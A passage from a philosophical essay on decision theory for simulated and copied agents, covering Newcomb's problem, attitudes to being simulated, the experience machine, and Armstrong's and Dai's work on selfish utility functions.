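The credences also become harder to interpret as probabilities of being simulated. In another version of the twins' case, a drug may make Dorothea choose at random, and her twin Theodora's behaviour depends on hers in a way that no fixed number of simulations could reproduce. One of Cooper and colleagues' methods gives Dorothea a credence of 2/3 that her choice is determining one of Theodora's decisions, and another gives her 5/6. Both methods allow her best policy, which is always to keep silent. Her credence seems to be a way to get the right decision from CDT, since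 there are no simulations for her to count.

The method fails in some cases where the other party's behaviour jumps. Cooper and colleagues report that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can always make CDT accept the best advance policy in such cases. Suppose a predictor can read the agent's exact probability of one-boxing and fills the opaque box if it is at least 0.9. The best policy is to one-box with a probability of exactly 0.9, which secures the million and adds $1,000 one time in ten. CDT accepts a random choice only if both acts have the same expected utility. If some credence in being the simulated agent made them equal with $1,000 in the clear box, two-boxing would look better with $2,000 there, although the best policy would still be 0.9. For CDT to accept that policy in both cases, the agent's credence would have to change with the amount in the clear box.

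Cooper and colleagues also assume that copies who choose at random choose independently of one another, and they find that their results do not hold without this assumption.

### Several unreliable simulations

Neal's example, in which a predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority, shows how the advance view and the chooser's own view can agree. The predictor can't measure a brain perfectly, so it adds some randomness to each simulation and runs several. Neal considers only the variation that arises when the participants deliberately choose at random.

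If each participant one-boxes with probability *r*, the probability that at least two of the three simulations one-box is 3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³. The real agent's expected payoff is $1,000,000 times that probability, plus $1,000 × (1 − *r*). The payoff is highest when *r* is about 0.9998, the probability Neal recommends.

The two simulations other than the chooser disagree, and so let a simulated chooser decide the prediction, with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). For a follower of CDT with a credence of 3/4 in being simulated, the gain from one-boxing is therefore

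3/4 × 2*r*(1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This is zero at the same value of *r*, so the participant is content to randomise in the way that is best for the real agent. The policy is also stable, because if all participants were slightly more likely to one-box, each would do better to two-box, and vice versa.

But by the same formula, a participant who was sure that all the others would two-box should two-box as well. With *r* at zero, its choice can't change the majority, and one-boxing has an expected cost of $250. If everyone reasoned this way, the real agent would leave with only $1,000. This can't happen when the predictor runs a single simulation, because that simulation's choice always decides what goes into the box. With three simulations, it requires participants to be almost certain that the others will two-box, since a participant who thinks each of the others has even one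 chance in a thousand of one-boxing does better to one-box.

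## Does an agent need a special aversion to being simulated?

An agent who might be the simulated one might also stop existing within the hour. Most people would mind that, but the calculations so far mostly leave out how bad being simulated might be and count only what the real agent receives.

The simulated agent and the real agent have the same experiences until they choose, so an agent that cares only about its experiences seems to have no reason to treat being simulated differently from being real. Someone could conclude that an agent that does treat them differently must consider being simulated bad in itself.

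Decision theorists have no standard term for a utility function of this kind. We can call it *simulation-averse*, but that phrase could describe three attitudes:

- *Penalty*: the agent subtracts a fixed amount from its utility if it is simulated, whatever else happens.
- *Discount*: the agent gives less weight to whatever happens to simulated agents, good or bad.
- *Ordinary fear*: the agent is afraid of what someone may do to the simulated agent, and knows that it may be that agent.

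### A penalty that cancels

Suppose an agent fully values the real agent's money but thinks that being simulated is as bad as losing $10 million. It thinks it has an even chance of being simulated and expects the other agent to take one box. Without the penalty, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 on average and two-boxing is worth $500,500. The penalty takes $5 million off both figures, leaving −$4,000,000 and −$4,499,500, so one-boxing is still better by $499,500.

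The same is true of any penalty *c*. With *p* as the credence in being simulated and *k* as the weight of concern, CDT's gain from one-boxing is

*p* × [(*k* × $1,000,000 − *c*) − (0 − *c*)] − (1 − *p*) × $1,000.

The two *c* terms cancel because a simulated agent incurs the penalty whichever choice it makes. They also cancel under EDT if, as Neal assumes, the choice gives no evidence about whether the agent is real or simulated.

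The penalty could still affect other decisions. Someone who dreads being simulated might refuse to let the predictor scan her. If she dreads the end of the simulation, she also has a reason to deliberate as long as the predictor allows, since the simulation will probably end soon after she chooses. But her dread gives her no reason to favour either one-boxing or two-boxing.

### A button that creates copies

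The penalty can matter if an agent's choice is evidence that it is simulated, as in the game that the identical egoists play in *Simulation argument meets decision theory*. A woman called X sits at a computer with two buttons, "sim" and "not sim". If she presses "sim", she gets a utility of 1 and the computer runs 1,000 copies of her, each facing what seems to be the same choice. If she presses "not sim", she gets 0.9 and the computer creates no copies. A copy gets 0.2 for pressing "sim" and 0.1 for "not sim", and its buttons create no further copies. Because the agents are identical, they all press the same button.

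A copy gets 0.8 less than the original whichever button it presses, so being simulated carries a fixed penalty of 0.8. Under CDT, this penalty cancels as before. Pressing "sim" is worth 0.1 more to both the original and a copy, so a follower of CDT presses it whatever her credence that she is a copy.

EDT gives the opposite advice. An agent who presses "not sim" can infer that there are no copies, so she must be the original and will get 0.9. An agent who presses "sim" can infer that there are 1,001 agents in her position, only one of them the original. If she gives equal credence to being each of them, her expected utility is

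(1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0.2) / 1,001,

or about 0.201. A follower of EDT therefore presses "not sim". If copies received the same payoffs as the original, she would press "sim", which would then be worth 1 instead of 0.9. Her choice changes once the penalty for being a copy exceeds about 0.1001.

Readers of the post disagreed about which button to press. Several thought "sim" was obviously right because it yields more in either position. Others pointed out that the same reasoning supports two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The post's author agreed with the second group, arguing that the choice determines how likely it is that you have been the original all along.

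One reader defended pressing "sim" by analogy. Erasing the best evidence of global warming from everyone's mind would make people expect a catastrophe less without making one less likely. Similarly, pressing "sim" lowers X's expected payoff only by making her unsure who she is, and the original still leaves with 1 instead of 0.9.

The same reader thought this defence depends on a bodily theory of personal identity. If psychological continuity is enough, each copy has as good a claim as the original to be X's continuation, so pressing "sim" exposes her to a much lower payoff. A follower of CDT who accepts a psychological theory may therefore also have a reason not to press "sim". But this reason comes from her view of who her successors are, and she needn't think being simulated is bad in itself. She would have the same reason if the copies were flesh and blood and received the same low payoffs.

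### When the best act depends on who you are

A few readers suggested reversing the copies' payoffs, so that a copy gets 0.1 for pressing "sim" and 0.2 for pressing "not sim". The original still does better by pressing "sim", but a copy does better by pressing "not sim", so a follower of CDT has to ask whether she is more likely to be the original or a copy.

Her answer depends on what she expects to do. If she is sure she will press "sim", she is almost certainly a copy and should press "not sim". If she is sure she will press "not sim", she must be the original and should press "sim". If she can randomise, and her copies would randomise independently with the same probabilities, she can choose a probability that makes the two buttons equally good. The stakes are 0.1 whether she is a copy or the original, so the buttons are equally good when she thinks the two are equally likely.

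Thirders and halfers in the Sleeping Beauty problem would choose very different values for *s*, the probability of pressing "sim". On average, there are 1,000 × *s* copies for each original. A thirder divides her credence in proportion to these numbers, so she is content to randomise when *s* is 1/1,000. A halfer's credence that she is a copy is *s* × 1,000/1,001, so she presses "sim" with a probability of about 0.5005.

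On either view, the agent wants the larger payoff for herself, and one button gives it to her if she is the original and a different button if she is a copy. She therefore prefers different buttons in the two positions, even though her utility function contains no dislike of being simulated.

### A discount on what happens to simulated agents

A discount can change an agent's choice even if the choice gives it no evidence about whether it is real or simulated. For example, suppose an agent in a game must choose between two acts, C and D, and thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. The payoffs go to the agent itself.

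| | If the agent is real | If the agent is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| C | −10 | 10 |
| D | 50 | −100 |

If the agent gives both positions full weight, C has an expected utility of 0 and D has one of −25, so it chooses C. Let *w* be the weight it gives to what happens to it if it is simulated. The expected utility of C is then 5*w* − 5 and that of D is 25 − 50*w*, so the agent prefers D if *w* is below 60/110, or about 0.55. This threshold is the ratio of D's advantage over C if the agent is real (60) to its disadvantage if the agent is simulated (110).

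With a weight of 0.001, C is worth about −5 and D about 25, so the agent chooses D. This makes it hard to threaten, because if someone created the simulation only to push the real agent towards C, a strong enough discount would defeat the plan. But if the agent is simulated, it loses 100 when it could have gained 10.

A discount is therefore almost the opposite of fear, since an agent terrified of what might happen to it in a simulation would give the −100 more weight. If the agent learns for certain that it is simulated, the discount multiplies both remaining payoffs, 10 and −100, so it no longer affects the comparison and the agent chooses C to avoid the loss. Oddly, the agent doesn't avoid the loss when it thinks there is an even chance that it is simulated.

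The discount has the same effect on choices as a lower credence in being simulated. An agent that gave full weight to both positions would also choose D if its credence in being simulated were below 6/17, or about 0.35.

In Newcomb's problem, discounting what happens to the simulated agent changes nothing, because the simulation ends whether that agent takes one box or two. The discount would matter only if it also applied to the money that the simulated agent secures for the real one. That would just mean caring less about the real agent's gain, and a dislike of being simulated would hardly justify it, since the real agent spends the money in the real world.

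### Ordinary fear

Dr. Evil's fear of torture is enough to make him surrender, without any added penalty or discount. An aversion to being simulated couldn't explain his choice, because his duplicate is physical, not simulated.

We can test for a special aversion by swapping the two agents' fates. Suppose the Philosophy Defense Force could reach the moon and threatened to torture the original Dr. Evil instead of the duplicate. If he has a credence of one half that he is the duplicate, he has exactly as much reason to surrender as before. An agent with a special aversion to being a copy would not treat the two threats as equal.

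A reader of the button game asked whether anyone would still press "sim" if copies received a horrible punishment instead of a small reward. If the computer punished only copies that pressed "sim", anyone who might be a copy would have a reason not to press it. If it punished every copy whichever button it pressed, CDT would ignore the punishment as a fixed penalty. So fear affects a CDT agent's choice only when the choice could affect whether the feared outcome happens.

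An agent that doesn't mind being simulated and doesn't care whether the real agent gets the million could also one-box out of ordinary self-interest. Suppose that if a simulated agent one-boxes, then before ending the simulation the predictor gives it an hour of pleasure, which it values at $5,000. With an even chance of being simulated, a follower of CDT expects to gain half of $5,000 and lose half of $1,000 by one-boxing, for a net gain of $2,000.

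An agent that cares only about its own experiences can care whether it is the real agent or the simulated one without having a special aversion to being simulated, because the two agents' experiences match only until they choose.

### The experience machine

Someone might still think that simulated life is worse even if it feels the same. The best-known test of this idea is Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves you back. While connected, you don't know that a machine produces these experiences. Everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick first imagined people connecting for two years at a time, and in 1989 for the rest of their lives.

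If how well a life goes depended only on how it feels, the experience machine would be a good choice. Most people refuse it, and many philosophers have concluded that contact with reality is good for us in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats this as an inference to the best explanation, in which the value of reality would explain why people refuse. The inference is weaker if something else explains the refusal equally well.

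In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) reports that 66 of the 79 first-year students given Nozick's scenario, about 84 per cent, preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who preferred reality gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a worry that the machine might fail. Löhr later found similar mistakes among philosophers.

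People may also refuse Nozick's machine because they prefer to keep the life they have, which psychologists call *status quo bias*. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking people to imagine that their whole life so far had taken place in a machine and that they could now leave. When life outside meant being in a maximum-security prison, only 3 out of 24 chose to leave. That result shows little, since someone could value reality highly and still not want to spend it in prison. In a fairer version, he told people only that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, and 59 per cent stayed connected. De Brigard (2025) still argues in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that status quo bias and aversion to risk may explain the refusals.

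Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his time in a machine. Of those asked, 55 per cent chose the machine. Weijers concluded that this fairer test gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

Changing the method of delivery also changes the answers. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29 per cent chose the machine and 53 per cent the pill, but the pill leaves people's perception of the world intact. Someone who takes it keeps contact with reality but gives up feelings that fit their situation, so the result doesn't show how many people would accept a simulated life.

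Part of people's attachment to reality is attachment to other people. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, surveyed Americans online about a machine in which the user meets no real people. Of 140 participants, 42 per cent thought that connecting would be best for them. In a second version, their family and friends had all entered their own machines and would never be in contact again. Of the 101 people who read this version, 68 per cent thought it best to connect. These figures come from workshop slides, but the difference is large, and it suggests that people value reality much less when their loved ones are no longer in it.

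Other philosophers compare whole lives instead of asking whether to connect. Roger Crisp describes two lives that feel exactly alike. In one, a person writes a great novel and makes scientific discoveries, and in the other, a machine produces the same experiences. Many people think the first life is better. In a survey by Rowland, over 90 per cent said that a stranger should choose the life in touch with reality, but the survey didn't let them say that the two lives were equally good. Choosing the real life also requires no sacrifice in this comparison, so even someone who was 99 per cent sure that only experiences matter should choose it in case they are wrong. The answers therefore can't show how much people would give up for contact with reality.

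A preference for reality is common, though the surveys leave its strength uncertain, and it may partly be a preference for familiar lives and people. People object to Nozick's machine because they would lose real friends and achievements. That is not quite the same as disliking being simulated, since someone in the machine is still a human being, but one with misleading experiences.

### What a preference for reality does to the simulated agent's choice

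A commenter in an online discussion of simulations distinguishes two kinds of benefit. *Solipsistic benefits*, such as pleasure, are just as good in a perfect simulation. *Accomplishment benefits*, such as being a good friend to someone, depend on more than how things seem. If the simulated agent enjoys solving a puzzle while it deliberates, its enjoyment is as good as the real agent's would be, but if it writes an affectionate letter to its sister, she will never receive it.

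An agent that values accomplishment has a reason to hope that it is the real one, because much of what it does during a simulated hour will have no lasting effect, whichever boxes it takes. But its choice of boxes affects the real world even if it is simulated, so one-boxing is the only useful thing it can then do for its sister. A preference for reality can therefore give the simulated agent a reason to help the real one.

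The two agents can also share a dislike of simulation. Someone might think that every simulated mind makes the world worse, no matter whose mind it is, as a vegetarian might think every slaughterhouse does. The real agent and the simulated agent would then both wish that the predictor had used another method. In the button game, this attitude would give X a reason not to press "sim" if she is the original, because she would be creating 1,000 simulated minds. In Newcomb's problem, it would not affect the choice, since neither act creates or prevents a simulation.

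A penalty that applies only when "I" am simulated treats the simulated agent and the real one differently. But a utility function can contain such a penalty only if its value already depends on which individual the agent is, so the penalty can't be the source of that dependence. The pleasure-seeking agent's utility function has the same dependence without any penalty.

The penalty is also not enough to make the simulated and real agents want the predictor to do different things. A soldier may hate being the one sent to hold the bridge and still want the rest of the army to escape. Similarly, a simulated agent could hate its own position and still take one box so that the real agent gets the million.

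## What does selfishness mean for an agent that has copies?

An egoist wants things to go well for himself. In ordinary life he never has to say who that is, because only one person remembers his past, lives in his body and will wake up in his bed tomorrow. When a predictor simulates him or a machine copies him, several people may fit parts of that description, so it becomes unclear which outcomes he should prefer.

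Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that selfishness is harder to define than altruism because the usual description of it is incomplete for an agent that may have copies, a problem he had explained in an earlier online discussion. Suppose a man expects his future selves to form a single, slowly changing line through time, and says that he values only their happiness. This is a normal description of selfishness, but it is not yet a utility function, because it covers only histories with a single line of future selves. It leaves open what he wants if there are two lines, or if someone exactly like him exists and he doesn't.

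Several utility functions fit the man's statement wherever it applies and disagree everywhere else. Armstrong thinks they have an equal claim to be called selfish, and that it is pointless to argue about which one really is. Similarly, a will that leaves a house "to my son" is clear while its writer has one son, but if he has a second, the wording doesn't determine who gets the house.

### A coupon that pays on tails

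Armstrong's main example and the forum post *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* both adapt a thought experiment of Bostrom's into a decision about money. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two identical people in separate, identical rooms. Nobody can tell whether anyone else exists. Each person may buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most a selfish person should pay for it?

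Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one exists if it lands heads, and it is equally likely to be either of them. Because they are identical, they make the same choice. If everyone who is offered the coupon buys it for £*x*, Sleeping Beauty's results depend on which kind of egoist she is.

| What happens | Probability | Value if she is indifferent to worlds without her | Value if she cares about her exact replacement |
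|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |

The two kinds of egoist differ only in the middle row. The first has an expected utility of −*x*/4 + (1 − *x*)/2, or 1/2 − 3*x*/4, so she will pay up to £2/3. The second has an expected utility of −*x*/2 + (1 − *x*)/2, or 1/2 − *x*, and will pay only up to £1/2. If the coupon costs 60p, the first expects to gain 5p by buying it and the second expects to lose 10p.

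Neither egoist would give up a penny for the other woman on tails, but they disagree about worlds in which they don't exist. The first reasons that because she is selfish, such a world doesn't concern her. The second sees no real difference between a world where she is the only person and one where the only person is exactly like her. Armstrong defends the second view by asking whether we would treat a friend differently if we learned that she was a perfect copy and that the original had never existed.

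The middle row matters, even though anyone thinking about the coupon already exists, because Armstrong's agents choose as though they were setting a rule, before the toss, for everyone who will face the same choice. They use only the probabilities of the coin and of who gets created, so they need no credence about which person they are. The two prices are still the ones we would expect from a thirder and a halfer.

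The discussion of *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* tries to settle the matter by putting a gnome in each room before the toss. Each gnome cares only about the money in his room, and he exists however the coin lands, so he learns nothing from his own existence. His room has a 1/4 chance of being empty, a 1/4 chance of holding someone after heads and a 1/2 chance of holding someone after tails. He therefore advises paying up to £2/3.

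Someone replied by making each gnome care about the nearest human. A gnome in an empty room then cares about the woman next door, and the price falls to £1/2. A defender of the higher price answered that a selfish woman should ignore this gnome, because he cares about worlds that mean nothing to her. That is true if she is indifferent to worlds without her, but the gnome argument was supposed to settle whether she should be.

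### From theories of identity to utility functions

Armstrong's online discussion also describes a way to turn a theory of personal identity into a utility function. The agent cares about someone's welfare if and only if the theory says that person is her. She cares about whoever has her body under a bodily theory, and about whoever inherits her memories and beliefs under a psychological one. Even the non-branching condition, which Armstrong finds mildly ridiculous, gives her clear preferences. If she accepted it, she would pay to stop a machine from making a second copy of her, as she would pay to avoid death.

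The recipe also allows for partial identity by giving some people less weight than others. Suppose Sleeping Beauty gives her replacement a weight of *r*, where 0 means no concern and 1 means full concern. Her highest price is then £2/(3 + *r*), which is about 57p when *r* is one half.

Concern does not have to be symmetric or transitive, as identity does, so the forgotten library fine that is a problem for Locke's memory theory is not a problem here. The student can care about the old woman even if the old woman does not care about the student. Armstrong calls such values inelegant but not ridiculous.

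He treats punishment similarly. If an offender has lost all memory of his crime, we may not know whether he is still the person who committed it. But the person who planned it presumably cared whether his future self would go to prison. Punishing the man who has forgotten can therefore deter others from planning crimes, whatever we decide about his identity.

In the 2017 paper, Armstrong says that we should infer identity from preferences, and that agents with different preferences can end up with different concepts of identity. Suppose a machine scans a traveller, destroys her and builds an exact copy in another city. On his view, a traveller who steps in cheerfully cares about whoever steps out at the other end, and we can use that concern to define what counts as her survival. She need not have discovered beforehand that she will survive.

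Armstrong calls the agent who pays up to £2/3 *physically selfish* and the one who pays up to £1/2 *psychologically selfish*. The second label fits only loosely, because Snow White is equally like Sleeping Beauty on heads and on tails, yet the psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares about her only on heads. A commenter asked why anyone would care about people like herself only in worlds where she doesn't exist.

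Armstrong compares this pattern to Nozick's closest continuer theory. When Sleeping Beauty exists, nobody is closer to her than she is, and when she doesn't, Snow White is the closest. He told the commenter that he was describing a possible set of values, not claiming that anyone ought to have them. The paper likewise adopts the two labels as definitions and sets aside the theories behind them. So we can't use a theory of identity to price the coupon until we have decided what the theory implies for people who never existed.

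### What altruists would pay

Armstrong compares the two egoists with three other kinds of agent. One is devoted to a cause, such as making paperclips, and will spend all her money on it. He calls her *non-indexical*, and her utility function is non-self-centred in the sense used here. The other two are altruists, one concerned with the total welfare of everyone who exists and the other with the average.

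| Agent | Value on heads | Value on tails | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted to a cause | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | £2/3 |
| Altruist, total welfare | −*x* | 2 − 2*x* | £2/3 |
| Altruist, average welfare | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |
| Psychologically selfish | −*x* | 1 − *x* | £1/2 |
| Physically selfish | −*x* if she exists, otherwise 0 | 1 − *x* | £2/3 |

Paying £2/3 means accepting odds of two to one on tails, and paying £1/2 means accepting even odds. The agent with a cause pays more because two people buy coupons on tails, and the cause gets the profit from both. Her expected utility, 1 − 3*x*/2, is twice that of the physically selfish agent, so the two always agree about whether to buy.

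We therefore can't tell from the price whether an agent is selfish, but we could tell by offering Sleeping Beauty the chance to give up one chocolate so that Snow White got three. The altruist who cares about total welfare would accept, and both kinds of egoist would refuse.

An altruist who cares about the average also has to decide whose welfare to include. If one bystander exists whichever way the coin lands, the most she would pay rises to £4/7, about 57p. With ten bystanders it is about 65p, and as their number grows it approaches £2/3. The discussion of *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* adds an altruist who cares about everyone's money, but only in worlds where she exists. She would pay up to £4/5, more than any of the others, because she counts both profits on tails and ignores half of the losses on heads.

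"Selfish" has more than one meaning here. Armstrong applies his theory to a philosopher who must bet on whether the universe is small, with one philosopher like him, or large, with a trillion trillion of them. Armstrong says that a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds, which is true if the philosopher is psychologically selfish. But if each possible philosopher is equally likely to be the only one in the small universe, a physically selfish philosopher would accept odds of a trillion trillion to one on the large universe, because he almost certainly wouldn't exist in the small one.

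### Adding or averaging two possible selves

When Sleeping Beauty wakes, she doesn't know whether she is Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, so on tails there are two people she might be. So far she has valued each world as if she did know. A commenter pointed out that a selfish agent could either add the two women's gains or average them. The highest price she would pay is £2/3 if she adds and £1/2 if she averages. Adding differs from altruism because an agent who adds stops caring about the other woman once she learns which of the two she is.

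Armstrong thinks averaging over copies makes sense when their number changes in ways nobody could notice. He imagines a person whose mind runs on several computers at once, all in exactly the same state. During the day she eats a chocolate bar and stubs her toe. If she averages over her copies, she has no reason to pay to have more computers running during the chocolate and fewer during the pain. The commenter was less sure that the number of copies is irrelevant, and thought she should certainly pay if the copies could be told apart.

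The commenter's main objection to averaging is about what happens when the agent learns her name. If she learns that she is Sleeping Beauty, she can ignore the world where only Snow White exists. Tails is then twice as likely as heads, and only one person in each remaining world could be her, so she will pay up to £2/3. The same reasoning gives the same price if she learns that she is Snow White.

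So she pays at most £1/2 before she learns her name, though she knows she would pay £2/3 after learning it, whichever it was. This makes her easy to exploit. If she already owned a coupon, she would sell it for 55p, hear her name and buy it back for 65p, losing 10p. An agent who adds does not change her price in this way. Neither does a halfer who gives equal credence to being either woman on tails, because learning her name leaves her credence in tails at one half.

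### Armstrong's reply about linked decisions

Armstrong answered that the problem disappears if the agent takes account of *linked* decisions, meaning decisions for which some combinations of choices are impossible, as when identical agents must choose alike. A link is *self-confirming* if believing in it leads the agents to make it true. In a game like Drescher's, where each player can cooperate with the other or betray him, players who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, so the belief is true. If they believe they will choose differently, each does better by betraying, whatever he expects the other to do, so both betray and the belief is false.

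An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts self-confirming links with any other agent that would do the same. It then chooses what is best given those links, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

Once the psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty has learned her name, she can reason that Snow White, on hearing hers, would think the same way and make the same choice. If Sleeping Beauty would pay 60p, Snow White would also pay 60p in the world where Snow White is alone. Sleeping Beauty cares about that loss, so her highest price stays at £1/2, and nobody can exploit her by telling her who she is. If she treated the decisions as separate, she would leave Snow White's loss out of her calculation, and her highest price would rise to £2/3.

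The commenter replied that links don't help the agent who averages. Giving something up in the actual world can be sensible if another possible self would gain more by it, but once this agent knows her name, she doesn't care about worlds without her. She would regret refusing a coupon at 55p whether she turned out to be Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, so neither woman gains from the refusal.

Armstrong then replied, more convincingly it seems, that this agent has no consistent utility function over worlds. On tails, she averages over the two people she might be, as though she cared about them equally. On heads, she counts the loss in full whichever woman exists, but once she knows her name, she counts it only if that woman is her. If she gave the heads worlds half weight from the start, to allow for the chance that she wouldn't exist, the most she would pay is £2/3, both before and after she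 learned her name.

The objection therefore succeeds against averaging over the people one might be, but not against valuing one's exact replacement. However, the second attitude is consistent only if Sleeping Beauty treats her decision as linked to one that she cannot influence, possibly made by someone who never existed. CDT does not allow this. Armstrong admits that a follower of CDT could object to the principle he uses for selfish agents, but replies that even such an agent would want others, including its own future copies, to follow that principle.

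### Does this tell us whether the simulated agent and the real one share a self?

Armstrong would tell Ruth's simulated copy to ask how much it values what Ruth gets, instead of whether it is the same self as Ruth. A follower of CDT needs to know this weight of concern, *k*, before choosing a box. If the copy already has a complete utility function, it has nothing further to find out.

But the copy started with the wants of a woman who had never had a copy, so only one person had ever fitted the description "me". Every choice she made fits both a utility function with a *k* of 1 and one with a *k* of 0. So if Armstrong is right, there may be no fact yet about whether the simulated agent wants Ruth to have the million. It has to extend its values to a new case, and it can't work out which extension to adopt just from knowing that several are possible.

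In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a defender of the lower price has no special concern for the person who would have been in his room if the coin had landed differently, because they share no past self. He would care about another possible self who came from the same earlier person. By this standard, the simulated agent has some reason to care about Ruth, because both come from the woman the predictor scanned. But this is only one of several versions of selfishness, and an egoist who cares only about whoever continues him from now on would reject it.

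One reader doubted that all the versions are equally good. Suppose two people agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds, and then argue about the first penguin they see. Their agreement about the familiar cases doesn't settle the argument, but there may still be a right answer. Similarly, the correct theory of identity might fit our concept better than its rivals.

The comparison shows that Armstrong has to show more than that ordinary cases leave the matter open. Zoologists could settle the question about penguins by studying their anatomy and ancestry. Finding out where Ruth's soul went might settle the question about her copy. But if Parfit is right to reject souls, we already know everything relevant about the copy and still disagree about whether it should care what Ruth gets. Armstrong seems right that no further discovery about the copy would end that disagreement.

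Some of these utility functions may still be more reasonable than others. When Parfit argued that a double success can't be a failure, he gave a reason to care about both of the people who would result from dividing him. An egoist could find this convincing and change his values. Theories of identity could then help him choose a utility function, which is much of what philosophers hoped to get from them.

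Armstrong also suggests that evolution produced both people's concern for their future selves and their belief that they will be those future selves. Most people would instead say that the belief explains the concern: they care about the person who will wake up in their bed tomorrow because they will be that person. A gene is more likely to spread if the person carrying it avoids stepping off cliffs, whatever that person thinks about identity, and people can do more for their own future selves than for anyone else, even an identical twin. This explains why self-concern is so strong, but it can't show that the belief is false, since evolution also favoured the true belief that falling off cliffs is dangerous.

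Before the scan, Ruth may also wonder whether she will experience waking up in the simulation. Deciding how much to care about the simulated agent doesn't answer that question. Armstrong thinks such questions may be ambiguous, because "I expect to see this" is hard to distinguish from "I expect someone exactly like me to see this".

### Why selfish values may not survive copying

Some selfish utility functions may still be worse than others by their own standards. An example appears in the discussion of Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* An egoist is about to be copied, after which one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist cares about both future copies and hopes the chooser will pick the two units. But if the chooser is the same kind of egoist, it will take the one unit for itself.

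The original egoist therefore has a selfish reason to change its values before the copying begins. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is "not a stable concept", because agents that could redefine their own selfishness would want to do so. In the online discussion he says that most self-centred utility functions are unstable in this way, whereas many non-self-centred ones are stable. An agent that wants paperclips is happy for its copies to want paperclips too, but if an agent wants things for "me", its copy will want them for the copy instead of the original.

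Armstrong mentions that an egoist can avoid the conflict by binding itself in advance, adopting a decision theory that chooses policies before the copying, or coming to value all its copies equally. A selfish agent that gives less weight to later selves can also be stable if the weight falls by the same proportion each year, since the relative weight of any two future dates then stays the same. Other patterns of discounting make it disagree with its future selves even if nobody copies it.

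In a related discussion, a reader asked why his present preferences should bind his future selves, since he would hate to be bound by what he wanted at age nine. His objection is a good reason for caution when the later self will know more. But the chooser in Dai's example may have learned only which copy it is, and the earlier egoist already knew that some copy would learn this.

This instability gives egoists a reason to change their values only before they are copied. If at nine Ruth wants to be rich at noon, she would like the simulated agent to wake up caring about her. But if the simulated agent wakes up with a *k* of 0, raising *k* wouldn't benefit anyone it cares about. The test also can't rule out some selfish values. Someone who regarded himself as a new person at every moment, and didn't care about the later ones, would soon die, but he wouldn't consider that a failure.

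Dai asks how people could have come to have selfish values at all, and describes three possible designs for a selfish agent:

- It values only what it perceives.
- It has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent itself.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about those who haven't made the same observation.

The first and third designs are unstable. Both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, although before the coin toss they would have wanted to be agents who pay. The second design is stable, but Dai points out that people aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. A commenter suggested that a brain needs only a way of pointing to its owner, just as "page 40" refers to page 40 of whichever book you are holding. Human selfishness may work this way, but a pointer doesn't make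 selfishness stable under copying, because the same pointer in a copy's brain refers to the copy.

An agent of the third kind that noticed its values shifting could freeze them as they were. Dai thinks a human might instead decide that the shifts had been a mistake and rewind to earlier values. Anyone who rewound to before the first observation would care about everyone again and no longer be selfish. Ruth's copy would need to rewind only to nine o'clock, before the predictor scanned Ruth. At that time Ruth wanted the woman who would wake at noon to be rich, and a copy that wanted this again would take one box. Dai does not know whether freezing or rewinding is right. A copy that now cares only about its own experiences has no selfish reason to rewind.

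## What must a utility function contain if it is not centred on the self?

If Ruth's simulated copy went back to the values Ruth had at nine o'clock, it would want a particular woman to be rich at noon, whether or not it was that woman. A utility function not centred on the self works the same way. Replacing "me" with a name is harder than it sounds, because whoever writes such a function has to settle questions about "me" that rarely come up in ordinary life.

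### Histories with and without a "you are here" mark

Readers of *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, the post about X and her two buttons, disagreed about what a utility function should evaluate. It could assign a number to each world history, which is a complete account of everything that ever happens, or to each pair of a history and an individual in it.

If X and all 1,000 copies press "sim", a function over pairs gives that history a value of 1 if the agent is X and 0.2 if she is a copy. A function over histories gives it a single value, whoever the agent is.

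One reader thought that only utility functions over histories make sense, and that the post's first description of the agents was contradictory, because physically identical agents can't have different goals. Another reader answered that the agents share one function, which takes the individual as an input. That seems to remove the contradiction, just as two neighbours can follow the same rule, "Phone your mother on Sunday", and call different women.

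Someone also objected that X could know the entire history of her universe and still not know whether it was worth 1 or 0.2 to her. Someone replied that she can weight each value by her credence in being that individual. A follower of CDT does the same with *p* in Newcomb's problem, so a function over pairs can guide a choice. But the values must be on a common scale. One reader imagined that X wanted paperclips while her copies wanted to save human lives, and asked how she could compare 10 paperclips with 2 million lives.

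Another commenter suggested turning a function over pairs into one over histories by adding up the values a history has for each individual in it. If everyone presses "sim", the total is 1 + 1,000 × 0.2, or 201. If X presses "not sim", there are no copies and the total is 0.9. Agents who shared this function would all press "sim".

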